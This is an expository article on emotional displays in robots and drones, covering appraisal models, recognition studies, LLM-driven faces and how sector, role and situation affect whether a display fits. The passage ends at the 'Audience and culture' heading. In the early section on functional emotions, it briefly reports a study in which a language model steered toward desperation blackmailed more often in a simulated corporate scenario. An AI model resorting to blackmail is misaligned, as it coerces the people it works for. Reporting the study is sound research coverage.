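# Should Robots and Drones Display Emotions, and Should It Depend on Where They Work?

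## What an emotional display is

An emotional display is any face, voice, movement, light or wording that makes a machine appear to have an emotion, whether or not it has one. Researchers have tried such displays on humanoid robots, desktop robots, voice assistants and drones, and in 2026 companies sell companion robots that use them. People disagree about whether machines should display emotions at all, and about whether the same rule can apply in a living room, on a farm and in a police operation.

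Suppose a small drone with a screen for a face has 8% of its battery left. Its designer can have the screen show a battery icon with a thin red bar, or can make the drone look exhausted by having the eyelids on the screen droop and the drone fly low, wobble and respond late to commands.

Researchers have used both movement and facial expressions to display emotions on drones. In *Emotion Encoding in Human-Drone Interaction*, Cauchard, Zhai and colleagues (2016) proposed that a drone could look tired when its battery runs low, scared when its pilot orders it out of range, and confused when it cannot interpret a command. Their drone had no face, so it showed exhaustion by flying close to the ground at 1.1 miles an hour and waiting three seconds before reacting to a command. Their cheerful version, the "Adventurer Hero", flew at 7.7 miles an hour with spins and flips. In *Elicitation of Emotional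 Responses to Flying Robots with Facial Expressions*, Herdel, Kuzminykh and colleagues (2021) drew cartoon eyes, eyebrows and mouths for six emotions and showed people pictures and videos of them on the body of a commercial drone.

### Status signals, displays and feelings

The battery icon is a status signal, a cue that reports a machine's condition without presenting it as a feeling. The drooping eyelids are an emotional display. Both can convey the same information, and the main argument for the eyelids is that more people will notice it. A battery readout helps only if somebody looks at it and understands it, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Want Your Drone to Have Emotions* points out, whereas an untrained person can recognise sluggish movement and yawning noises as tiredness. Cauchard's team adds that only one person can hold the remote control, while everyone present can watch the flight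 path.

An emotional display is easier to misread than a red low-battery bar. Twenty people watched a drone meant to seem exhausted perform five tasks on a lawn, then picked one word for it from a list of eight. Of these, 45% chose one of the intended words (sleepy, dopey or sad), while 30% chose "grumpy", the most popular single answer. Counting any further words people had circled raised the success rate to 80%, though extra guesses would raise it anyway. One viewer quoted in IEEE Spectrum thought the drone was slow to respond because it was "mad or stupid".

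People also respond to a display in ways they would not respond to an icon. When Herdel and colleagues showed a video of the drone with a sad face, more than a third of the participants suggested helping or comforting it. But one participant who saw the scared face wrote that it would have to be "a fake fear" because robots do not feel.

That remark brings in felt emotion, which is separate from both the icon and the eyelids. A felt emotion is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever has it, and a tired face on a screen is not evidence of one. In the flying experiment, the tired look was not evidence of a low battery either, because the experimenter picked the exhausted profile from a drop-down menu. So a display need not match the machine's physical condition or its feelings, if it has any.

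A machine could also have an internal state that works somewhat like an emotion, which falls between a face picked from a menu and a felt emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. These representations affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", the model's rate of blackmail in a simulated corporate scenario rose from 22% to 72%. They call such states functional emotions and stress that the finding does not imply any subjective experience.

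Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even that name overstates what the model has. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and readies the body for action. They see no comparable changes in the model, only learned representations of emotion concepts. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews this study and two similar ones and concludes that researchers have not yet tested for several key features of pleasant and unpleasant states.

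A drone can droop its eyelids at 8% battery without any elaborate emotional processing inside it. In *Robots and emotion*, Savery and Weinberg (2021) surveyed 1,427 publications on the subject and found 232 that focused on processing emotion inside the robot, rather than detecting it in people or showing it. The sensible working assumption is that an ordinary robot or drone displays emotion without feeling it.

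### Describing an emotion

Psychologists have several ways of describing emotions, and robot designers borrow from them. One way is to rate an emotion on two scales, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the person feels). Exhaustion is unpleasant and low in arousal, fear is unpleasant and high in arousal, and excitement is pleasant and high in arousal.

The scales are useful because people often judge a display's valence and arousal correctly but miss the exact emotion. Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, showed 100 people ten clips of Reachy Mini, a desktop robot with a moving head and antennae but no facial expressions. People named the exact emotion 30.5% of the time, but chose a word with the right valence 65.9% of the time and the right arousal 67.8% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the scales, since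 a blind guess at valence is right about half the time and a blind guess among some twenty emotion words is hardly ever right. But the gain is clear for the sadness clip, which 55% of people named correctly and 98% described with a word that was both unpleasant and low in arousal.

Another way is to sort emotions into a short list of kinds. In this theory, basic emotions are those that people everywhere share and recognise. The usual list is the psychologist Paul Ekman's six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians?* (Wang, Hespanhol and Tomitsch, 2024) reviewed 25 studies of robots without a human shape, 19 of which used such categories. Psychologists still argue over the list, and *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reports proposals with two to eighteen emotions.

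Not every emotion suits every machine. Cauchard and colleagues took most of their drone's emotions from Disney's seven dwarfs. They left out disgust because it made little sense to them on a drone, and anger because they considered it dangerous on a machine with exposed propellers. Tiredness is not one of Ekman's six emotions, but it is unpleasant, and Williams counts fatigue among the states that feel good or bad. A drone that looks exhausted therefore presents itself as feeling something.

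Appraisal explains why an emotion arises, which neither the scales nor the list does. In this step, someone judges an event against goals or norms, and that judgment determines which emotion results. Goldenberg and Gross note that the same event can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent.

Suppose the drone's battery falls to 8% directly above its charging pad. None of its tasks is at risk, so a calm face would fit. If the battery falls to 8% over a lake, far from home, the drone may not get back, so fear would fit. If the pilot has overridden two warnings, anger might also fit. Moerland and colleagues describe anger as the result of judging that a situation harms one's goals, blaming whoever is responsible, and feeling at least some power. Programmers give the drone its goals and can write judgements like these as rules. Some start from the OCC model, a theory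 of appraisal named after Ortony, Clore and Collins.

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits or mental states to something that is not human. For example, one person who watched Cauchard's drones complained that the "Anti-Social" version "just kind of moped around". Wang and colleagues describe an innate human tendency to see life, emotion and intelligence in moving objects. This tendency makes emotional displays easy to produce but also hard to avoid. A drone with a weak motor may look sulky even though nobody designed it to.

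Finally, deployment context covers the sector a machine works in, its role there, the people present and the moment in the interaction. An exhausted face on a toy drone at a birthday party may get a laugh, but on a drone searching for a missing hiker, it may make the hiker's family think the search is failing. A drone that counts sheep may have nobody nearby to see its face.

### Three reasons for a display

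A designer may have a machine display emotion to report its internal state, to respond to the user's emotion, or to meet a social expectation in the situation. In *Emotion Expression in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Fischer, Jung and colleagues sorted 27 conference papers on emotionally expressive robots along these lines. Eleven papers based the display on the robot's internal state, twelve on the human partner, and only two on the situation. Each reason implies a different rule for when the machine should display emotion.

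A display meant to report an internal state has to track that state. The drone should look exhausted whenever its battery is below, say, 15%, no matter who is watching, and stop looking exhausted once somebody charges it. A tired look on a full battery is a fault, like a fuel gauge stuck on empty. The display conveys only the state of the battery, which an icon could also convey, so the designer has to show that the eyelids convey it better.

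If the display is meant to respond to the user, the user's emotion triggers it, and the robot's battery is irrelevant. Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, had NAO, a small humanoid robot, talk with 42 university students about sleep and caffeine in exam periods. In one version, software transcribed what the student said, identified the main emotion in the words and chose a line for the robot that matched it. In the other, the robot kept to neutral lines. Students credited the matching robot with more mental states and more empathy. It did not persuade them about sleep and caffeine any more than the neutral robot did, but with 27 people in one group and 15 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

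This kind of rule depends on reading people correctly. The software in that experiment used only the words, so a student who said "great" in a miserable voice could have received a cheerful reply.

The remaining reason, which Fischer and colleagues think their field has neglected, is that people often show an emotion because the occasion calls for it. They cite an older observation that bowlers smile when they turn round to their team-mates, not when they make the hit. They tested the idea on robots with an online survey that 372 people completed. Each person chose a kind of chocolate and then watched a video in which a robot said that kind was not available. When the robot added "Oh, I'm really sorry" and similar phrases, people rated it friendlier, warmer, more polite and more engaging. Danish speakers also found the apologetic robot more formal, but speakers of the other languages did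 not. A designer who follows this reason needs a list of occasions, such as greetings and apologies, and some knowledge of local custom, but the robot does not have to monitor its own battery or the customer's mood to apologise.

The rules can easily conflict. Suppose the drone has 8% of its battery left when it delivers a present to a delighted child. A designer who wants it to report its battery level would make it look exhausted. One who wants it to respond to the child would make it look delighted. One who follows convention would make it look pleased during the handover and drop the expression on the way home.

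### Two questions and four answers

Whether robots and drones should display emotions and whether the answer should depend on where they work are separate questions. Someone can say yes to the first and no to the second, or refuse to answer the first until they know what the machine is for.

Some designers want machines to display emotions widely. Cauchard and colleagues expect these displays to make drones easier to understand and accept. Wang and colleagues have similar hopes for self-driving cars, which passers-by have thrown rocks at.

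The directly opposed view is that a machine should never display an emotion it does not feel. The drone that acts exhausted would have to go back to its battery icon, both at the party and over the lake. Anyone who holds this view must also decide whether having a functional emotion counts as feeling something.

Others would base a robot's emotional displays on its setting. The same drone could then have a lively face at a party and a blank one at a traffic stop. Fischer and colleagues lean toward this view when they advise designers to fit displays to the activity, the robot's role and the local culture.

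The choice of display can also depend on what the machine is. Under the policy that its proponents call emotional alignment, a machine should elicit feelings that fit its capacities and its moral status, meaning whether it matters morally for its own sake. What the drone ought to display would therefore change if it gained a mind that could suffer, but not merely because it moved from an orchard to a police station.

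## How robots and drones produce readable displays

Suppose a drone's battery falls to 8% while it is flying over a lake. A program appraises this event against the drone's goals, updates a stored emotional state, and turns that state into an expression, such as a movement, a light, a sound or a face. In this case, the drone droops its eyelids, and a person on the shore interprets the expression.

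Most recognition experiments start halfway along this chain. The designers pick an emotion, the robot displays it, and people say what they think it is. These experiments can test whether people recognize a drone's display of fear, but not whether a working drone would display fear at the right moment.

### From an event to an emotion

Designers often borrow the appraisal step from the OCC model, which *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence* (Bartneck, Lyons and Saerbeck, 2017) calls the standard model for generating emotions in artificial characters. The model has 22 categories of emotion, grouped by what the character is reacting to. Events that help or harm the character's goals produce joy, distress, hope or fear. Actions that meet or break its standards produce emotions such as pride in its own conduct or admiration for somebody else's. Objects produce love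 or hate, depending on whether they suit its tastes.

Bartneck and colleagues divide the program's work into four steps, using the example of a character that likes bananas and receives a bunch from its user. The program first identifies which emotion categories apply: satisfaction at gaining the food, admiration for the gift, love for the bananas, and pity for the user, who now has fewer. It then calculates the strength of each emotion. A tenth banana in quick succession should produce less enthusiasm than the first, so the program has to keep a history, which the original OCC model does not describe. Next, it combines the result with the character's existing emotional state, and finally it picks an expression.

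Turning an emotion category into a facial expression loses a lot of detail. A face limited to Ekman's six basic emotions has only a smile for all eleven positive OCC categories and four expressions for the eleven negative ones. Its surprised expression matches no OCC category. Viewers can recover some of the lost detail from context. A mother's smile looks like pride when her son receives his degree and like love when she turns to her husband.

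The rules can be very simple. A table from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, gives a bad event a negative desirability score, which produces distress. A good event with a likelihood above 0.5 produces hope, which becomes satisfaction if the event happens. A bad event that happens to someone the character dislikes produces gloating.

These rules are short because they leave out the hard part, deciding whether an event is good or bad and for whom. To pity the user, the program needs a record of what the bananas mean to the user and whether it is on good terms with the user. Bartneck and colleagues argue that programmers have supplied such knowledge only for very limited worlds, and that listing everything that might happen in a home would be very difficult. Programming a drone that flies one fixed route should be easier, since fewer things can happen to it.

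Designers can also use OCC to plan a drone's emotions in advance, without giving the drone an appraisal program. In *Crafting for Emotion Appropriateness in Affective Robotics*, Herdel and Cauchard (2024) used the model to work out which emotions should and should not fit a series of situations, then matched them to four emotions that people can recognise on drones. They made two videos of 3 minutes 35 seconds each, one with the fitting emotions and one with the unfitting ones, and 100 people evaluated them online. Attitudes toward the drone's emotions differed significantly between the videos. OCC helped the designers produce a contrast that viewers noticed, but a drone in flight would have to appraise situations itself.

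### A blocked path, in numbers

For example, a delivery drone might find scaffolding blocking its route. The numbers here are illustrative. Valence and arousal each run from −1 to 1, and before this the drone had a valence of 0.2 and an arousal of 0. The program classes the scaffolding as a bad event with a desirability of −0.8, because the parcel may arrive late. Nobody is to blame, so the emotion is distress, which the designer has placed at a valence of −0.8 and an arousal of 0.4.

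To keep the drone's mood from changing abruptly, the program averages the new values with the old ones, giving a valence of −0.3 and an arousal of 0.2. If the scaffolding is still in the way at the next check, the program averages again and gets −0.55 and 0.3.

The designer also needs formulas that turn valence and arousal into the drone's expression. For example, its speed in metres per second could be 3 + 2 × arousal, and its height in metres could be 2.5 + valence. Its light could be green when valence is positive, amber from 0 down to −0.5, and red below that.

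| | Cruising | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.55 |
| Arousal | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Speed (m/s) | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Height (m) | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.95 |
| Light | green | amber | red |

The formulas work, but they produce a poor display, because hardly anyone on the ground would notice a change from 3.0 to 3.4 metres a second. By contrast, Cauchard and colleagues made their cheerful drone fly seven times as fast as their exhausted one. In the second check, the propellers also come down to just above a tall person's head, so the drone would need a minimum height that no emotional state could override.

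Some emotions are also close together on the valence and arousal scales. If a person had blocked the route on purpose, the drone might display anger, but anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated. Some designers therefore add a third scale, dominance, for how much in control the character appears. Dominance is high for anger and low for fear.

The formulas above are guesses, and Bartneck and colleagues warn that designers who have to invent such mappings may build in their own biases. Designers do have some evidence to start from. Rogel and colleagues describe an experiment by Erel, Hoffman and Zuckerman with a robot that could move in only two ways. People associated movement upward or toward them with more positive emotion, and movement downward or away with more negative emotion. Software can also learn the mapping. According to *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), earlier researchers trained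 a separate model of movement for each emotion, which was inefficient and generalised badly. Sripathy and colleagues instead learned a single mapping from a robot's trajectories to valence, arousal and dominance, which also covers the emotions in between.

### Face, voice, movement and light

A face can show the most detail, but only at close range. On a drone 50 metres away, a screen 20 centimetres wide looks less than half as wide as the full Moon, and an eyebrow one centimetre thick is too fine for normal eyesight to resolve. A two-metre dip in the drone's flight path spans more than four Moon widths at that distance.

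The screen also has to face the viewer, but a quadcopter can fly sideways or backwards, and people often see it from below. Cauchard and colleagues chose flight paths partly because people would not always see a drone's face during an interaction. Their participants stood next to the experimenter on a lawn, so the advantage of flight paths at 50 metres is inferred from geometry and was not tested. The lawn was also fairly sheltered from the wind, and gusts in a street might make a drone displaying cheerfulness wobble much like one displaying exhaustion.

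People can hear a voice while looking elsewhere, so voice is useful in a quiet kitchen. Near propellers or heavy machinery, people may miss a sigh or a change of tone. An earlier drone, Daedalus, used its propeller noise as part of the display, together with head movements and eye colour.

At night, a light can be visible from much farther away than a face, and noise does not affect it. But bright sun can wash it out, and a colour has no fixed emotional meaning. Lights also have other uses. Wang and colleagues list experiments in which self-driving cars use patterns of light to show their mode or their intention to yield. On aircraft, red and green lights mark the left and right sides. People could easily mistake the red light in the scaffolding example for a navigation light or a low-battery warning.

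Using several channels at once helps only if they agree. Bartneck and colleagues point out that a character is unconvincing if it smiles while speaking in a monotone or looks angry while behaving cooperatively.

### What people recognise

Cauchard and colleagues began with eight emotional states, and five members of their design team planned how a drone would move in each one. Several of the plans were nearly identical, which showed that flight could not clearly distinguish all eight states. Before any participant saw the drone, the team merged dopey, sleepy and sad into the exhausted drone, grumpy and shy into the "Anti-Social" drone, and happy and brave into the "Adventurer Hero".

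Ninety percent of the 20 participants chose "happy" or "brave" for the Adventurer Hero, but only 45% chose an intended word for the Anti-Social drone and 45% for the exhausted one, for an average of 60%. Someone picking one of the eight words at random would be right 25% of the time for the Adventurer Hero and the Anti-Social drone, and 37.5% of the time for the exhausted drone, which had three correct answers. Nine people chose an intended word for the exhausted drone, and seven or eight would be expected to do so by guessing. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people can recognise a cheerful flight path, weaker evidence for an anti-social one, and almost none for an exhausted one.

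Participants generally understood what the drone was doing, such as responding late, and were less sure about the emotion behind it.

People recognized emotions more often from faces, at least on a screen. Herdel and colleagues ran two online studies with 98 people each. In the first, people saw pictures of a drone with 18 different facial expressions, covering six emotions at three intensities. In the second, they watched videos in which the drone approached for ten seconds with a neutral face, stopped, and then changed its expression. The table compares the percentage of people who chose the intended emotion in these studies with the percentage for Reachy Mini, the desktop robot without facial expressions.

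| Emotion | Drone face, pictures | Drone face, video | Reachy Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 95 | 81 | 17 |
| Surprise | 92 | 87 | not tested |
| Sadness | 83 | 99 | 55 |
| Anger | 71 | 78 | 82 |
| Fear | 62 | 43 | 40 |
| Disgust | 29 | not tested | 0 |

The drone studies were easier because people chose among six emotions for the pictures and eight for the videos, compared with about twenty for Reachy Mini. Even so, disgust clearly failed on both machines. Half of the answers for the drone's disgusted face were sadness. Herdel and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought of disgust as an emotion a drone could have. The drawing probably contributed too, because people wrinkle their noses in disgust and the drone had no nose. The researchers dropped disgust from the video study.

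Fear is a more worrying failure, because a designer might want to use it as a warning. Only 43% of people recognised it in the video, while 24% chose sadness and 22% chose disgust. However, *Drone in love* (Herdel, Kuzminykh and colleagues, 2021), the full account of these studies, reports that people could make sense of differences in intensity within an emotion.

Bretin, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Drone's Digital Facial Emotions and Gaze*, had 25 people walk around a drone in virtual reality, which is somewhat closer to a real encounter than watching a video at home. The drone's screen displayed joy, sadness or anger, and its eyes either followed the person or looked away. People kept farther from the drone when it made eye contact than when it looked away, much as they do with other people. Participants who were new to drones, or who had neutral to positive attitudes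 toward them, were more sensitive to the emotion on its face. A drone with a friendly face may therefore still make people keep their distance if its eyes follow them.

Reachy Mini's results also qualify the idea that people usually get the valence right even when they miss the exact emotion. Only 17% named joy, but 80% described it with a pleasant word. However, among those who chose an emotion word, about 84% chose an unpleasant one for the pleasure clip and 76% did so for love. They mostly got the arousal right, seeing that the robot was subdued, but took it to be unhappy. Each clip also had sound, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of movement and sound.

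Calm contentment also seems hard to convey with a humanoid body. *PAMoR* (2026) describes a system that generates whole-body movements for the G1 humanoid robot from any combination of valence and arousal. Viewers recognised "excited" most often (49% of the time) and "relaxed" least often (21%). Overall, recognition rates approach those for human actors expressing emotions with their bodies. A home robot designed to look at ease could easily look miserable, so its designers should test for that before testing subtler expressions.

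A machine's task also affects how its mood looks. *PAMoR* cites recordings of actors performing everyday actions in different moods. Viewers recognised anger in all of the throwing trials and 89% of the lifting trials, but in only 25% of the walking trials. In *PAMoR* itself, the robot's punches and kicks looked aggressive before the system added emotion. A robot that throws sacks onto a trailer may therefore look angry when nobody intended it, and it may be hard to make one that walks between rows of crops look angry.

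### What language models changed

Bartneck and colleagues saw no practical way to write down all the world knowledge a robot would need to appraise events. Language models have made much of that work unnecessary. For example, developers don't have to write a rule that a flooded village is bad news, because a language model already classifies it as bad.

In *Xpress*, Antony, Stiber and Huang (2025) used this ability to animate a cartoon-like robot face. For a story, a language model splits the text wherever the mood shifts and notes when the robot will speak each segment. It then describes a suitable face for each segment, based on the story so far and its earlier descriptions, and turns each description into animation code. A 500-word story took about seven minutes to process, so the researchers prepared the faces in advance. In conversation, where this would be too slow, the system chose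 from a ready-made bank of 13 emotions at two intensities, checking the user's speech every five words.

Fifteen adults heard stories and another fifteen talked with the robot. On average, the listeners said the face suited the context 72% of the time, and those who talked with the robot said 75%. Answers varied widely, with one listener saying 20% and two saying 95%. Neither test included a hand-made face for comparison, so the figures do not show how much the language model helped. Eight children who heard the stories liked the faces, rating them 4.4 out of 5 on average.

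Most complaints were about intensity and timing. One person objected that there was "a lot of emotion for 'what did I eat?'" Some found the face slow to react, while another thought it changed too quickly, because it frowned at a late bedtime and smiled a moment later when the person reported feeling energetic. One listener got nothing from the changing colours, so designers who rely on lights may not reach everyone.

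*Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes the step in which a model names or describes an emotion. It drives the face with hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes, one for each token (a word or part of a word) in its reply.

To find valence in the hidden states, the researchers took 50 words that people rate as very pleasant and 50 that people rate as very unpleasant. The model stores a list of numbers for every word it can produce. Averaging the lists for the pleasant words, averaging those for the unpleasant words, and subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, v, that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. For each new hidden state h, the system then calculates

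valence = s(v · h) + b

Here v and h are both scaled to length one, v · h measures how far h points along v, and the constants s and b put the result on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers found directions for arousal and dominance in the same way.

The system next compares the valence and arousal with 13 reference points, each labelled with a neutral face or one of the six basic emotions. A point twice as far away gets a quarter of the weight. The result is a blend of seven ready-made expressions, which sets the positions of 29 motors in a robot head with silicone skin. The system doesn't use dominance in the blend, even though it helps to separate anger from fear.

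The face first moved after 0.96 seconds on average, compared with roughly 10 to 26 seconds on the same machine for systems that wait for the whole reply and then label its emotion. When the reply became more or less pleasant, the face moved in the matching direction on camera 87.5% of the time, against 50% for chance. The method also handled some sarcasm. The measured valence fell by 0.19 when the same cheerful words followed a description of something going badly.

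Twenty people then watched silent videos of the robot. They identified the intended expression 85.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for expressions that the researchers had adjusted by hand. Participants read the full sentence before each video and chose from only seven expressions, so they could often have guessed the emotion from the words. This may partly explain why the scores are far higher than Reachy Mini's. For sentences in which the emotion changed partway, people preferred the moving face 83.5% of the time, the same movements in a shuffled order 11.5% of the time, and a single fixed expression 5% of the time. This is good evidence that the timing of an expression matters. The robot does not yet combine these expressions with lip movements and audible speech.

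Both systems derive the displayed emotion from language, so the face reflects the battery level only if someone includes it in the text. A robot with 8% of its charge left will still smile while telling a happy story. That is fine for storytelling, but if a drone's face is supposed to warn its pilot, the designer still needs to link the display to the machine's condition.

### Recognising a display and wanting it

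Recognition tests measure whether people can identify an emotion, not whether they want to see it, and the two can differ sharply. People recognised anger most often on Reachy Mini, but it also made the robot seem least warm, with an average rating of 2.3 out of 7 compared with 5.2 for amusement. Designers who choose displays only by how recognisable they are can therefore make a robot less likeable.

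Displays also affect the viewer's mood. In Herdel and colleagues' video study, people felt worse after seeing the drone look sad, afraid or angry than after seeing its neutral face. The frightened face also left them feeling less in control. One participant wrote, "It's depressing and I would want to avoid it." A drone that needs help is less likely to get it from people who want to avoid it, however well they recognise its expression.

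Whether people welcome an emotion depends heavily on the situation. In *Exploring the Effects of Emotion Appropriateness on User Perception*, Herdel, Parmet and Cauchard (2025) treat this as a separate question from whether people recognize the emotion. Liu and colleagues reached a similar view of their own robot, whose face shows each change at once, whereas people often hide, soften or delay what they feel. The team plans to add a stage between the language model and the motors that can weaken, hold back or switch off an expression.

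## How the situation decides whether a display fits

A robot that can soften or hold back an expression needs a rule for when to do so. The usual advice is to suit the expression to the situation, but a situation includes the sector, such as a hospital or a warehouse, the robot's task, what is happening at the moment, and who is present. Each of these can change separately. In the same hospital, one robot may carry linen while another keeps a nervous patient company. That patient may be joking an hour before she hears a diagnosis, and her visitors may enjoy a cheerful voice that she finds insulting.

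Deployment context has four layers: sector, role, moment and audience, which includes culture. A display is appropriate if people judge that it suits its situation. The best way to learn how much one layer affects that judgement would be to change it and keep the other three the same. Experiments rarely do this, and it is especially hard with sectors.

### Sector

The clearest evidence on sectors concerns how robots look, not what emotions they display. In an online experiment, 119 German adults read descriptions of robots in an industrial, a service and a social workplace. The industrial robot helped workers assemble products and move parts. The service robot delivered goods, sorted parcels, cleaned surfaces and sometimes helped with customers. The social robot helped staff look after people and could join in activities such as exercise. For each workplace, participants chose three times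 between pictures of robots that looked more or less human. They were told that all the robots could do the same things.

| Human likeness of the chosen robot | Industrial (%) | Service (%) | Social (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 59 | 34 | 7 |
| Medium | 33 | 38 | 9 |
| High | 8 | 28 | 84 |

Eileen Roesler, who worked on a meta-analysis of many experiments on human-like robots, reports a similar pattern in ioplus' *Robots may be better than humans*. Human-like features had consistent benefits in the social domain, only a few in the industrial domain and none in the service domain. In a press release from idw, a German science news service, Roesler suggests that one reason is that such features can disguise the fact that a factory robot is a tool, which lowers people's trust in it.

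This is good evidence that people want different-looking robots in different workplaces, but it mostly doesn't settle whether they want those robots to display emotion. A robot arm with no face can still slump, and a humanoid can keep a blank expression. Someone who wants a human-looking robot in a care home may not want it to look sad. A factory worker who prefers a plain arm might still be glad if it recoiled visibly after nearly hitting a hand. The three workplaces also didn't include a farm or a police operation.

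When the descriptions changed the robot's sector, they also changed its job, for example from assembling products to looking after people. The service description covered both parcels and customers, and the choices in that column were spread almost evenly, probably because people pictured different jobs. If so, the job matters as well as the sector, and people might prefer a plain robot for doing a care home's laundry.

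In six workshops, 30 participants considered seven emotional states for drones in six broad roles across two sectors, emergencies and entertainment. They found each emotion appropriate in some contexts and inappropriate in others, which counts against any list of allowed or forbidden emotions for all drones. This result is easy to get, however, because each emotion needs only one situation where it fits and one where it doesn't. The roles and situations also varied along with the sector, so the result does not show that the sector made the difference. One recommendation from the workshops was to give drones a neutral expression as well as a broad range of emotions.

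### Role

People can react very differently to two robots in similar public places. In interviews in Dubai for *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (2025), people who worked with service robots described children running up to one robot and climbing on it. They also described a patrolling robot, "more like a police type", that people were scared to approach. These are anecdotes, and the robots differed in appearance as well as in their jobs. But a designer who puts a smile on the patrolling robot has to account for the wariness people already feel towards it.

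A role can also call for an emotion that differs from the other person's. Fischer and colleagues cite an example from Selting's research on conversation, in which a daughter was agitated as she told her father a story, and he stayed calm. His calm showed her that he thought she was overreacting. A friend might have shared her alarm. A robot that always matches the user's emotion couldn't respond as the father did, though a robot nurse may sometimes need to.

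Nobody in these examples varied one robot's role while keeping its appearance and surroundings the same, so there is less evidence about role than its importance in everyday life would suggest. People expect different facial expressions from a waiter and a judge, for example, even when both are delivering bad news.

### Moment

Researchers long paid little attention to the situation in which a robot displays emotion. Only two of the 27 papers that Fischer and colleagues reviewed, published from 2006 to 2017, based a robot's display on the situation. Twenty-four relied on the assumption that an expression has a fixed meaning, so that a happy face means happiness wherever it appears.

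To test a different view, Fischer's team started from an analysis of 332 human greetings. Neutral greetings, the kind people use with strangers, lasted about 0.2 seconds, and affectionate ones lasted two to four times as long. The team then set up two Keepons, small robots with simple bodies, named John and Jim. Thirty-six people met John and then Jim. Each robot turned, bowed, introduced itself and asked, "How are you?" For some people, John lengthened the last syllables of its phrases from about 170 to 320 milliseconds, while Jim spoke normally. For the others, Jim lengthened its syllables instead.

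The longer syllables did not significantly change how people rated John, but they raised Jim's average ratings, out of 7, from 3.9 to 5.3 for politeness, from 4.3 to 5.4 for friendliness, and from 3.2 to 4.8 for people's willingness to talk to the robot again. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people may have been too surprised by the first talking robot to notice its syllables, or had nothing to compare it with. Alternatively, people may have felt that Jim already knew them a little, having "heard" them talk to John. Several answered Jim with "still fine" or "still good". If so, an affectionate greeting would suit Jim better, because it suits an acquaintance better than a stranger.

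The experiment cannot settle which explanation is right. Jim always came second and had a different voice from John, so the voice may have mattered instead of the order. The team also analysed the two robots separately, and an effect that is significant for one robot but not the other is weak evidence that the effects differ, especially with 36 people. The experiment does show that adding about a seventh of a second of sound to each phrase can noticeably change how people rate a robot.

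*The Role of Emotional Expressions by Autonomous Agents in Road-Sharing* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows a self-driving car with animated, expressive eyes in four encounters with pedestrians. The car and its job stay the same, but what happens to it changes. Online videos of the encounters were shown to 106 people, and another 24 experienced them in virtual reality. The table gives the percentage of each group that recognised the intended emotion.

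| Encounter | Car's expression | Video (%) | Virtual reality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian waves the car through | Happy | 100 | 96 |
| Two people talking block a narrow path | Sad | 60 | 92 |
| A pedestrian stands in the way on purpose | Angry | 92 | 96 |
| A skateboarder rushes out in front | Afraid | 75 | 67 |

In each group, 46% mentioned that the happy eyes returned the pedestrian's courtesy, as a driver might by waving back. People took the angry eyes as a warning, and participants in virtual reality liked that the anger appeared a few seconds after the teasing began. Common sense suggests that angry eyes would have seemed bizarre in the first encounter, even though the street and the car's job were the same. Participants saw each emotion in only one encounter, however, so their reactions to an angry car after letting it pass were not tested.

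The encounter also affected which emotion people saw. Of the online viewers, 17% gave an answer other than "sad" for the blocked path because they thought another emotion suited it better. Psychologists have found the same with human faces. According to *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions*, a face that looks angry on its own tends to look afraid in a frightening context. The paper recommends aiming for a range of expressions that people find appropriate to the situation, instead of one correct expression. Machines without faces raise the same issue. Designers did not know how a household robot should display emotion across the contexts it would meet, so Wiltgen, Beer and colleagues (2010), in *The Interplay of Context and Emotion for Non-Anthropomorphic Robots*, evaluated context and emotion recognition together on the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner.

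Whether a display fits depends partly on what the other person has just done. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), participants acted as fellow customers and watched a researcher play a polite or rude customer dealing with a robot. Some felt more empathy for a robot that treated people as they had treated it. One wrote, "It feels weird if a robot ignores rude people and is too friendly." A smile that suits a polite customer can therefore seem odd when the customer is rude. A shop owner may still prefer that smile to a robot that responds rudely.

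Two experiments compared fitting and unfitting emotions more directly. In one, an online study of a delivery drone, Herdel and colleagues had 97 people evaluate appropriate and inappropriate emotions. People rated the drone's social skills, usefulness and ease of use more positively when its emotions were appropriate. The difference in usefulness is more surprising than the difference in social skills, because appropriate emotions do not help a drone carry a parcel. Comparing fitting with unfitting emotions does not show whether a drone with no emotions would have done just as well.

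In *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models* (Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues, 2023), 47 participants worked in person with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, to sort pictures meant to stir emotions. After each exchange about a picture, the language model GPT-3.5 used the last two turns of the conversation to pick an emotion for the robot. In one version of the game, the robot showed that emotion. In another, it showed an opposite one, looking happy when the model picked a negative emotion and sad when it picked a positive one. In a third, its face stayed neutral.

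People found the matching expressions more appropriate and more human-like, and they scored better in the game when the robot used them. The scores are stronger evidence than the ratings because they show a change in what people did. But the game was cooperative and designed to provoke emotions, and the robot paused for about a second to make each expression easy to notice. A matching expression might help less when someone is loading a lorry and barely looks at the robot. The research team also included staff of the company that makes Furhat.

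### Audience and culture

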